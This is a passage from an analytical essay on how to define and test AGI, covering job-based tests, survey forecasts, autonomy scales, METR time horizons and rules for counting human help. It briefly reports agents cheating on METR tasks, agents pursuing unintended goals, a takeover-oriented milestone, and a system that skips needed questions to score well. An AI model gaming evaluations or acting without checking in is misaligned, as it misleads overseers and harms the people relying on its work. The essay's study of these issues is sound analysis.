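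Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, though this doesn't make his claim false. Marcus's better objection, in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), is that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions". In a report of 10 September, the AGI Society likewise found that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or how much evidence would be enough.

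### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society then compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years, which Brockman and Huang had not done. It found that no test was generally accepted and that several had no results for Astra. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

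Astra's published scores varied widely. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, three benchmarks that give agents practical work. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI said that Astra had formalised and checked the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but that a more capable internal model had generated it.

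Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They consider success on eight of the ten to be strong evidence that a system is general. Marcus said Astra met one or two. The tasks include things many people can do, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours, as well as writing an Oscar-quality screenplay.

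Few well-educated adults could write that screenplay. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the business consultancy Forrester, uses the list as an example of critics moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. It adds that before Marcus turned to this harder list, he helped write the ten-domain definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. This criticism seems fair for the screenplay but not for the film or the video game. Even so, a system that failed only the few hardest tasks could still reach eight.

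Toby Walsh would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age that he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such gap doesn't show that a system isn't general, since capable adults have odd gaps too. A gap's importance depends on what it stops the system from doing. For example, a system that miscounts the windows in a drawing could still be an excellent translator, but it couldn't be a surveyor.

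Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it against. If that is true, nobody can say that Astra isn't AGI either.

On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that too many things influence share prices, and that real interest rates are a better guide to what investors expect. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year would push rates towards 10%. Astra barely moved real rates, which is good evidence that investors did not expect explosive economic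 growth. It is much weaker evidence of what Astra could do, since growth also depends on how widely firms use it.

### No line to cross

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Others have used this complaint to argue that AGI will never be a single event.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, argue that AGI is not a milestone. They say no level of capability brings sudden effects, because a technology changes the economy only as organisations learn to use it, which usually takes a long time. So by their account, if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have little reason to change course immediately.

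This is a good reason not to treat such an announcement as an alarm. It doesn't show whether a system could do people's jobs if they used it, which is what Nilsson wanted to measure. It also depends on how quickly people adopt AI, though the AI industry may be an exception. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed, because AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can.

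Another argument compares AI with machinery. In an exchange that the blogger Milan published, Andrew Conner imagines people in the nineteenth century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines now dig and bend metal far better than people, dishwashers wash dishes about as well as people and save them time, and sewing clothes is still mostly human work. So, on this view, there is no sensible answer to when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks.

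The analogy explains why progress in AI looks so uneven. Conner still thinks the claim that AI is better than nearly all people at nearly all tasks is meaningful, but he expects it to stay fuzzy enough that we might not notice the day it becomes true. Nilsson's fraction suits this situation well, because researchers can report that machines can do 40% or 90% of jobs without naming the day AGI arrived.

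### Why one sentence is not enough

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system "general" is incomplete without saying over which tasks, just as calling a town "nearby" is incomplete without saying near what. He examines common one-sentence definitions and finds that each leaves out something essential. "Human-level intelligence" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. "Able to solve any problem" would include the halting problem, which no program can solve. Narrowing it to problems that are solvable in practice makes the definition depend entirely on which problems are on the list.

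His alternative is a formula:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A, B)], with each task τ drawn from μ

- A is the system.
- μ is the mix of tasks, meaning how often each one comes up.
- Π is the system's score on a task, which can run from 0 to 1.
- B is the budget of computing, memory, attempts, time and tools.
- E means the average over all the tasks drawn.

Majumdar also proves that generality can be fragile. Suppose AGI must do at least 95% of tasks perfectly, and a system does exactly 95% perfectly and fails the rest. If the mix of work then changes so that 6% of tasks are of the kind it fails, it no longer counts as AGI, although the system itself has not changed. When a system is close enough to the standard, even a tiny change in the mix can have this effect.

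The fragility comes mostly from the cut-off, since the average in this example falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. This is another reason to report a fraction as well as a pass or fail.

He also proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This rules out a perfect test, but an estimate from a random sample of jobs is enough, just as engineers test software despite the halting problem.

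The job test provides most of what Majumdar asks for. The O\*NET list of occupations supplies the tasks, the random draw sets their mix, people who know the work do the scoring, and a new hire's training sets part of the budget. His argument is a serious problem for the Charter's one-sentence definition but much less of a problem for a written procedure.

### Are people general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) makes a deeper objection to the word "general". It argues that people are specialists, shaped by evolution for the skills that survival required, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who seems brilliant only because other people are worse at chess. He is bad at it compared with a computer, and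 writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

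Both sides can be right. People are not general over every possible problem, as Chollet also accepts, but a definition of AGI doesn't need them to be. It can use "general" to mean roughly the range of things people do, and a machine either covers that range or it doesn't. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a field's final goal should have an accurate name, and that copying human abilities is too narrow an aim because many useful tasks are beyond us. This is a good argument about what to build, but it doesn't show that asking whether machines can do human work is confused.

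They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that we do and can also do useful things that we can't. They say its progress is easy to measure by how quickly it learns new tasks. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, so the new term has the same gap as "economically valuable work".

### Different milestones for different purposes

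Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI, which she says "practically begs to be watered down", and prefers to choose a milestone to suit the question. Her own question is whether AI systems could take over the world, so she proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine the raw materials for chips, manufacture the chips and build the robots to do this work. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

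This milestone is much clearer than "AGI" and in one way harder to reach than the job test. Machines able to do every job would fall short if people were still running the power grid, because there might be no robots in place to take over if those people were gone. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage because she expects companies to automate AI production soon after they can. But it would be hard to say exactly when the milestone had been reached, because she expects a period when people do occasional tasks and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them.

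The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers people who reject AGI as vague by arguing that a destination looks vague only from close by. Someone setting out from Edinburgh for London knows where to go, but near the end of the journey might argue about whether a particular suburb counts as London. The argument would be a sign of having almost arrived. In the same way, hardly anyone wondered whether Deep Blue was AGI, but informed people disagree about whether Astra is.

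The reply is a good answer to the claim that AGI means nothing. But the traveller near London may still need to know which side of the boundary a house is on, for instance to find out which council collects the rent. People who have tied money or rules to the arrival of AGI also need a boundary, even if it is partly arbitrary. For the job test, where that boundary falls depends first on which jobs are on the list.

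## Which jobs count, and compared with whom

The claim that a machine can do "any job" has at least three readings. It may mean that the machine can learn any one job picked at random, or that it can do most jobs, which is roughly the reading in OpenAI's Charter. It may also mean that one machine can do every job at once, including those of a surgeon, a roofer and a tax adviser. A person can meet only the first of these standards, and only approximately.

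### Could any person pass?

Critics object to setting the pass mark at half of all jobs because no one has ever been able to do that many, let alone do each one better than its average worker. A machine that did this would have a far wider range than any human, even if it was only ordinary in each job. So a machine as capable as a person would fail the test, and only a superintelligent one would pass.

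The usual reply, which Muehlhauser made for his vocational exams, is that a person could train for almost any one of those jobs. The candidate trains only for the job the tester picks.

The two sides disagree about whether the candidate may be trained separately for each job. The critics take the test to require one trained candidate who can do every job, which is true of nobody. Their opponents think it is enough if, for every job, the candidate could do it after some training, which is nearly true of many people.

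Plenty of people could not become surgeons or concert violinists with any amount of training, so requiring a machine to pass every randomly drawn occupation would ask more of it than we ask of people. A fairer pass mark would come from human performance. If a capable adult could train for 80% of the occupations on a list, then a machine that passes 80% of the draws has the same range as that adult. The percentage is hard to find, since nobody trains the same person for dozens of occupations.

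It also depends on whether one counts workers or occupations. Some people believe that they could learn more than half of all jobs with about three weeks of training for each, because so many people work as cashiers, administrators or assembly-line workers. Suppose a town has 60 cashiers and 40 other workers, spread evenly over 20 other occupations. Somebody who can only work as a cashier can do 60% of the town's jobs counted by worker, but only 1 in 21, or about 5%, counted by occupation. Drawing at random from O\*NET, the US database of occupations, gives a geographer the same weight as a cashier.

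The gap between "any one job" and "every job" is much smaller for software than for people, because a developer can copy a program once for each occupation and train each copy separately. Given enough computers, a system that could learn any one job would soon amount to a workforce that could do them all. To compare a machine with one person, testers should therefore start each drawn job with a fresh copy. To find out whether a single system can do everything, they should keep the same copy throughout and recheck the earlier jobs at the end.

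The right reading depends on the claim. The random-job reading is enough to claim that a machine has roughly human breadth of ability. A forecast that machines could displace most workers requires them to be able to do most jobs, weighted by the number of workers in each. Only the claim that no paid work would be left for people requires them to be able to do every job.

Definitions of AGI also depend on which workers the system is compared with in each job. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. A system as good as the median professional in every one of these occupations would not qualify, even though it would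 have a wider range than any person ever has. No person would meet the standard either, since nobody is in the top tenth of translators, actuaries and lawyers at once.

### Tasks or whole jobs

Suppose an economy has ten jobs, each made up of ten equally valuable tasks. System A beats people at nine of the ten tasks in every job. System B beats people at every task in six of the jobs and can't do the other four jobs at all.

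| | Share of tasks | Share of whole jobs |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 0% |
| System B | 60% | 60% |

If "most economically valuable work" means most tasks, both systems qualify and A is well ahead. If it means most jobs, only B qualifies. A would fail whichever job was drawn, because an employer who replaced a worker with it would still need someone to do the tenth task.

But A might disrupt the economy more than B. If all the tasks take equally long, the ten left over add up to one full-time job. Firms could reorganise so that one person with the right skills did them all, and nine workers in ten would lose their jobs even though the system can't do any of those jobs alone. The task count is therefore the better guide to how much work could pass to machines once firms adapt, though the job count is better for judging whether a system can take a person's place in an unchanged firm.

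A system's success rate can also be much lower on whole jobs than on single tasks. If a job consists of ten tasks, and a system succeeds at each 90% of the time with independent failures, it completes all ten about 35% of the time. To complete the job 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99% on each task. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) projects that, if recent trends continue, leading models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. At those rates, with independent failures, they would finish a ten-task job between 28% and 74% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in the harder jobs, which would raise these figures, but models would still finish whole jobs less often than single tasks.

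### Two questions, two dates

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked AI researchers about both tasks and occupations since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and about 15% responded. AI Impacts paid participants and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be the main ones to reply.

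Each respondent saw one of two versions of the question, chosen at random. The task version, with 1,714 answers, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation version, with 774 answers, asked when machines could be built to do any given occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any aspect of work where being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a jury member.

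Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50% and the total number of people in each survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
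| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. The details here are from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks staff of leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the six venues it drew on. It collected the answers in December 2024, before the models that led people to announce AGI in 2026, so researchers asked today would probably give earlier dates.

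The gap is strange because occupations are made of tasks. Once machines can do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every occupation better, so the occupation date should be no later than the task date. The occupation question also allows a different machine for each job, which should make its condition easier to meet.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well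 defined, whereas "surgeon" brings to mind everything a surgeon does.

Other changes of wording had large effects. On the task question, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Because the answers are so sensitive to wording, the survey is weak evidence about when either event will happen. It is much better evidence that asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecast, since the date for occupations was more than fifty years later than the date for tasks in all four rounds.

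*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The deployment requirement would explain the gap if people considered adoption when they answered the question. They were told to set it aside, but some may have considered it anyway.

A poll that used a looser definition got very different results. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small and the respondents are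 different, so the wording can't account for the whole difference, though "a wide range" is much easier to satisfy than "every".

### Does physical work count?

Nilsson's sample of jobs included a roofer's helper, but many later definitions leave out physical work. FutureSearch, which compares researchers' forecasts over time, uses the point at which machines can do "most purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than people.

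A program without a body would fail a test that includes physical work, even if it could replace every lawyer, accountant and programmer. If the test leaves out physical work, a program could pass despite being very bad at working out how to get a sofa round the bend in a staircase, the kind of problem removal workers solve every day by thinking as well as lifting.

Adding one robotics task to a definition doesn't solve this. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, criticises a definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus that requires a system to assemble a model car from its instructions. Because robotics lags behind other AI, a system might be able to do remote jobs long before it met this definition. But a system could also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs, because the definition doesn't require carrying out long projects.

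A better way to separate a machine's mind from its body would be to have the AI control the best robot available and have a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can use the robot to tile a roof and the AI can't, the AI lacks an ability that people have. If neither can do it, the failure is due to the robot and should not count against the AI.

Many jobs also mix physical and non-physical work. An estate agent writes descriptions and negotiates prices, but also shows people round houses. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out the physical tasks in such jobs, so a system could outperform estate agents under its definition without being able to show anyone round a house. Excluding physical work therefore makes the definition a test of tasks rather than whole jobs.

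Forecasts don't show clearly how much difference it makes to exclude physical work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines human-level machine intelligence as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and its forecasters' median date was 2030. That is twelve years earlier than the latest AI Impacts date for every task, but the forecasters had chosen to enter a prediction exercise. The Forecasting Research Institute also leaves out physical work, yet the median expert on the panel it surveyed in April and May 2026 put AGI in 2050. Its definition set a very high standard of performance, and the survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming that this happened before 2100. The choice of respondents and the rest of the definition evidently matter at least as much as whether physical work counts.

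### Today's jobs or the jobs of the time?

More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what they did. A definition based on the work of that period could therefore count a fleet of tractors and combine harvesters as AGI, unless it also required generality. Nilsson's definition excludes them because it requires one system to learn all the jobs. The Charter's definition excludes them only if they are not "highly autonomous".

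Using the jobs that exist when a system is tested avoids this mistake but creates the opposite one, because people stop paying for work that machines do cheaply. By late 2025, AI agents could probably have done many of the jobs that clients posted on the freelance site Upwork in 2022. By then, though, many clients tried a chatbot first and posted only what it couldn't do. A system that could do every freelance job of 2022 might therefore do badly on new postings. If each new system is tested only on the work that earlier systems left over, machines could take on more and more of what people once did without seeming to get closer to AGI.

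If a definition measures work in money, the share of work a system can do depends on which prices are used. Suppose that people earn $80 billion a year from desk work and $20 billion from manual work. Then a system learns to do all the desk work for almost nothing. Competition cuts the price of desk work until all of it sells for $5 billion a year, while manual workers, now relatively scarce, earn $45 billion. The system does 80% of the economy's work at the old prices but only 10% at the new ones.

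Some people would accept the lower figure and say that AGI has arrived only if machines still do most of the valuable work after the economy has adjusted, because measuring work at old prices makes gradual change look like a breakthrough. If ordinary software took over half of today's tasks across fifty years, it might meet a definition based on today's prices, but nobody would feel that AGI had arrived.

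A fixed, dated list is better for a definition because a system's status then changes only when its abilities do. Requiring a single system to learn the jobs keeps the fifty years of ordinary software from qualifying. The date should apply to the human workers as well. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025. Without a date, an AI in 2030 would have to beat people using the AI of 2030, and a system that could do the whole job alone might lose to a person working with a copy of it. Jobs created after the date are still useful as an extra check, since developers can't have prepared a system for them.

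### Able to do the work, or already doing it?

If deployment is the measure, a program that could do everything a pharmacist does would not count wherever the law requires a licensed human pharmacist. A self-checkout till would look like a replacement for a cashier, although the customer does most of the cashier's work.

Some definitions that seem to be about capability include conditions on deployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercially available system, so it would exclude a model that a company kept for its own use, however capable. For example, the OpenAI model that generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof could not have qualified while it remained internal.

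Definitions differ on how much a system may cost compared with a human worker. AI Impacts requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, while the Forecasting Research Institute allows a system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If a person costs $40 an hour, a system that does the same work for $100 an hour meets the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit but not AI Impacts'. If computing then became cheaper, the same system could start to count as AGI under AI Impacts' definition without any change in its abilities. Reporting the cost next to the result is clearer than making it a condition of passing.

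Deployment still matters. Arvind Narayanan's conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) describes how his Princeton group studies what besides capability affects the use of AI agents, and tries to build those factors into its evaluations. This is the right approach for predicting unemployment, since a system won't displace workers if nobody is allowed to use it.

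Some obstacles to deployment are evidence about a system's ability, so testers should not dismiss them all as red tape. One way to tell which are evidence is to ask whether an employer would object to the same work from a person. If a hospital rejects a system because the law requires a human signature, the rejection is not evidence about the system's ability. If the hospital rejects it because it makes rare but dangerous mistakes, the system can't yet do the job, since a doctor who made the same mistakes would be fired.

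## What counts as working without intervention

A hospital could use a system that makes rare but dangerous mistakes if a doctor checked everything it did, but the system would fail the job test, which requires it to work without human intervention. Human doctors also ask colleagues for advice, wait for approval and have other people check their work, so "without human intervention" can't sensibly mean that nobody ever helps. Anyone who uses the job test needs a rule for how much help a system may receive.

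### Kinds of help

An intervention is any human act, during a piece of work, that the result depends on. People also help before the work starts, by setting the goal, and after it ends, by checking the result. The table compares the help employees normally get with help that would mean someone else was doing part of the job.

| Kind of help | What an employee normally gets | What would be too much |
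|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A brief, a deadline and a sense of what matters most | Instructions so detailed that writing them is most of the work |
| Answering questions | Facts and preferences that only the employer knows | Answers that are already in the files, or the same answer every week |
| Approving steps | Sign-off on a large payment or a letter to a client | Sign-off on every routine step |
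| Correcting errors | Feedback that the employee then applies | The same correction again and again |
| Rescue when stuck | Occasional help, after the employee reports the problem | Somebody watching in case it stops or goes round in circles |
| Checking the result | A review, or spot checks | Redoing the work to find out whether it is right |

Setting the goal and checking the result can involve a lot of labour that goes uncounted because it falls outside the work itself. For example, a lawyer who has to look up every case in a draft to confirm it exists has redone much of the research.

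Approvals are harder to score. A manager who approves every plan adds nothing to the result, but one who rejects a plan in five is doing some of the planning. Testers should therefore record how often the approver rejected a plan, as well as how often the system waited for an answer.

### The new-hire standard

The simplest rule would allow no interventions at all. It is easy to apply, and it fits the words "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's Charter. But many firms require a second signature on large payments, however trustworthy the employee, so a system could fail because of its firm's payment policy. It could also fail for asking about something it had no way of knowing, such as which of two clients the manager would rather keep waiting.

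A better rule is that a system works without intervention if it needs no more help than a competent new hire in the same job. An employer who replaces a clerk with a machine loses nothing if the machine asks as many questions as the clerk did. New hires are a fairer comparison than long-serving staff because, like the system, they start without knowing the firm's customers, files and habits. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, makes a similar comparison. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

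Some new hires need far more help than others, and some managers supervise more closely, so critics could call this rule vague. Testers can make it more precise by giving the same job to several competent newcomers, recording how many minutes of help each one gets, and passing the system if its total falls within their range. The system's total also includes help that no person would need, such as a restart after it freezes.

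A trial also has to last long enough for new human workers to become less dependent on help. Suppose a new bookkeeper asks 30 questions in the first week and 3 in the tenth, while a system asks 30 every week. They look equal in the first week, but by the tenth the system needs ten times as much help.

The record also has to show who gave the help. If a second AI model answers the system's questions or approves its plans, no human has intervened, and the second model is part of the system being tested. Ordinary dealings with customers and colleagues don't count as intervention either, and neither does a signature that the law requires no matter who does the work.

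### Autonomy as an ability and as a choice

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems by performance and generality, and added a separate scale for autonomy. Its levels describe how a person and an AI system share the work.

| Level | Role of the AI | How people and the AI share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts |
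| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when somebody asks |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals and tasks |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does some of the parts |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works fully autonomously |

Morris and colleagues say that a system's abilities "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, but that people may still prefer a lower one. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, people would sometimes drive by hand to learn, to take a driving test, for fun, or because bad weather had made the sensors unreliable. Each level also brings its own risks. Someone who uses an AI as a consultant may trust it too much, and a fully autonomous agent may pursue goals that its owner never intended. Choosing a level is therefore partly a decision about safety.

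How closely a firm supervises its AI doesn't show how much supervision the AI needs. A columnist for the Argentine news site Infobae compares AI that people can leave alone to an employee who has the keys to the office. A fair test would give the system the same access as a new hire, with the same limits on what it may spend, delete or send.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a newer scale, uses numerical thresholds instead of roles. It has five levels:

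- **AAI-0, fixed automation:** scores at least 0.95 for autonomy on scripted work, but small changes break it.
- **AAI-1, agents built on language models:** score at least 0.5 for autonomy on bounded tasks, and can use three or more tools with at least 60% success when conditions change slightly.
- **AAI-2, self-improving AI:** keeps improving for at least seven days in a row in at least one field.
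- **AAI-3, "Baby AGI":** improves in several fields, plans well, coordinates reliably and keeps track of projects for at least 30 days.
- **AAI-4, full AGI:** can go on maintaining itself and extending itself to new tools.

The lowest level has a higher autonomy threshold than the next one up because a fixed script, like a thermostat, needs little help with its simple task. A low number of interventions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the work was. The thresholds are more precise than the roles in Google DeepMind's scale, but testers can measure a system's autonomy only after someone has decided to let it act alone.

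### Why reliability decides the matter

How much help a system needs depends mostly on how often it makes mistakes. Small chances of failure build up over the steps of a task, as they do over the tasks of a job. If mistakes are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

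| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting a system's error rate to a tenth lets it do ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Over 1,000 steps, a system that gets 99% of them right needs about ten corrections from its supervisor, and one that gets 99.9% right needs about one.

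People also make many mistakes, but they get through long jobs because they notice and fix many of them. A system that gets 1% of its steps wrong and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it finishes the 100 steps about 90% of the time. A system that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none would do equally well.

Real mistakes are not independent. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were which could give the ones it always failed to a person and let it do the ones it always got right unsupervised, but an employer who didn't know would have to check everything.

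Repeating each task shows whether a system makes errors at random or always fails the same tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of getting any question right would score about the same, since 0.91^5 is 62%, and so would a model that always got five questions in eight right and always failed the others. Somebody would have to check every answer from the first model, but the second could work alone on the questions it can do, if anyone could identify them in advance.

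### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that takes reliability into account. It estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that METR expects the agent to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself may work alone for much less than two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

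METR measures it in three steps.

1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some tasks METR relies on estimates instead.
2. It runs the agent on each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
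3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizons are the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%, according to Infobae. An employer who wanted it to succeed four times in five would have to give it tasks about a tenth as long as those it completes half the time.

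The two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve. Its form is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, k comes out at about 0.6. The curve then gives a horizon of about 18 minutes for 90% success and about 20 seconds for 99%. The last figure lies far outside what METR tested and should not be taken literally. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

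A fixed success rate is also a different standard from matching a new hire, because people fail long tasks too. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR's human testers failed by giving up, submitting wrong answers or running out of time after eight hours. An alternative is to look for the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than people. The online post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses this comparison. The figure in its title, more than 800,000 years, is useless as a forecast but shows how much the answer can depend on the human baseline.

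The ordinary figures are uncertain too. METR's margin of error for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limit. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the model it uses to estimate horizons, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned on its results page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

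The longest tasks also had the most doubtful successes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. As of October, Metavert found no 80% horizon for any of the newer leading models. It put the horizon's recent doubling time at about 129 days. If that rate held, the 80% horizon would grow from 70 minutes to a full working day in about a year.

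An extra hour of time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming a steady relation between a task's length and its difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

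The bigger question for the job test is how closely METR's tasks resemble jobs. Each task is self-contained and has a clear measure of success. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledged, including that agents never have to deal with anyone else. METR also says agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole of the work than when automatic checks scored it. It warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

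OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison, using figures for the company's own research staff. It estimates that by October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

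These rates are much lower than a 12-hour horizon would suggest, although how people estimated the hours may explain part of the difference. An insider can do in three hours what takes a newcomer far longer, so OpenAI's three-hour tasks may be harder than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is real and widening, because at 80% reliability OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

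METR has since changed its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is closer to an employee's job, because the person who set the work judges its quality.

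### Systems that should have asked

A test that only counts interventions rewards systems for never asking for help. Suppose two systems each have to pay 100 invoices, and two of the invoices have new bank details, a common sign of fraud. One system pays 98 and asks about the other two. The other pays all 100. The first system had two interventions and the second had none, so the careless system scores better.

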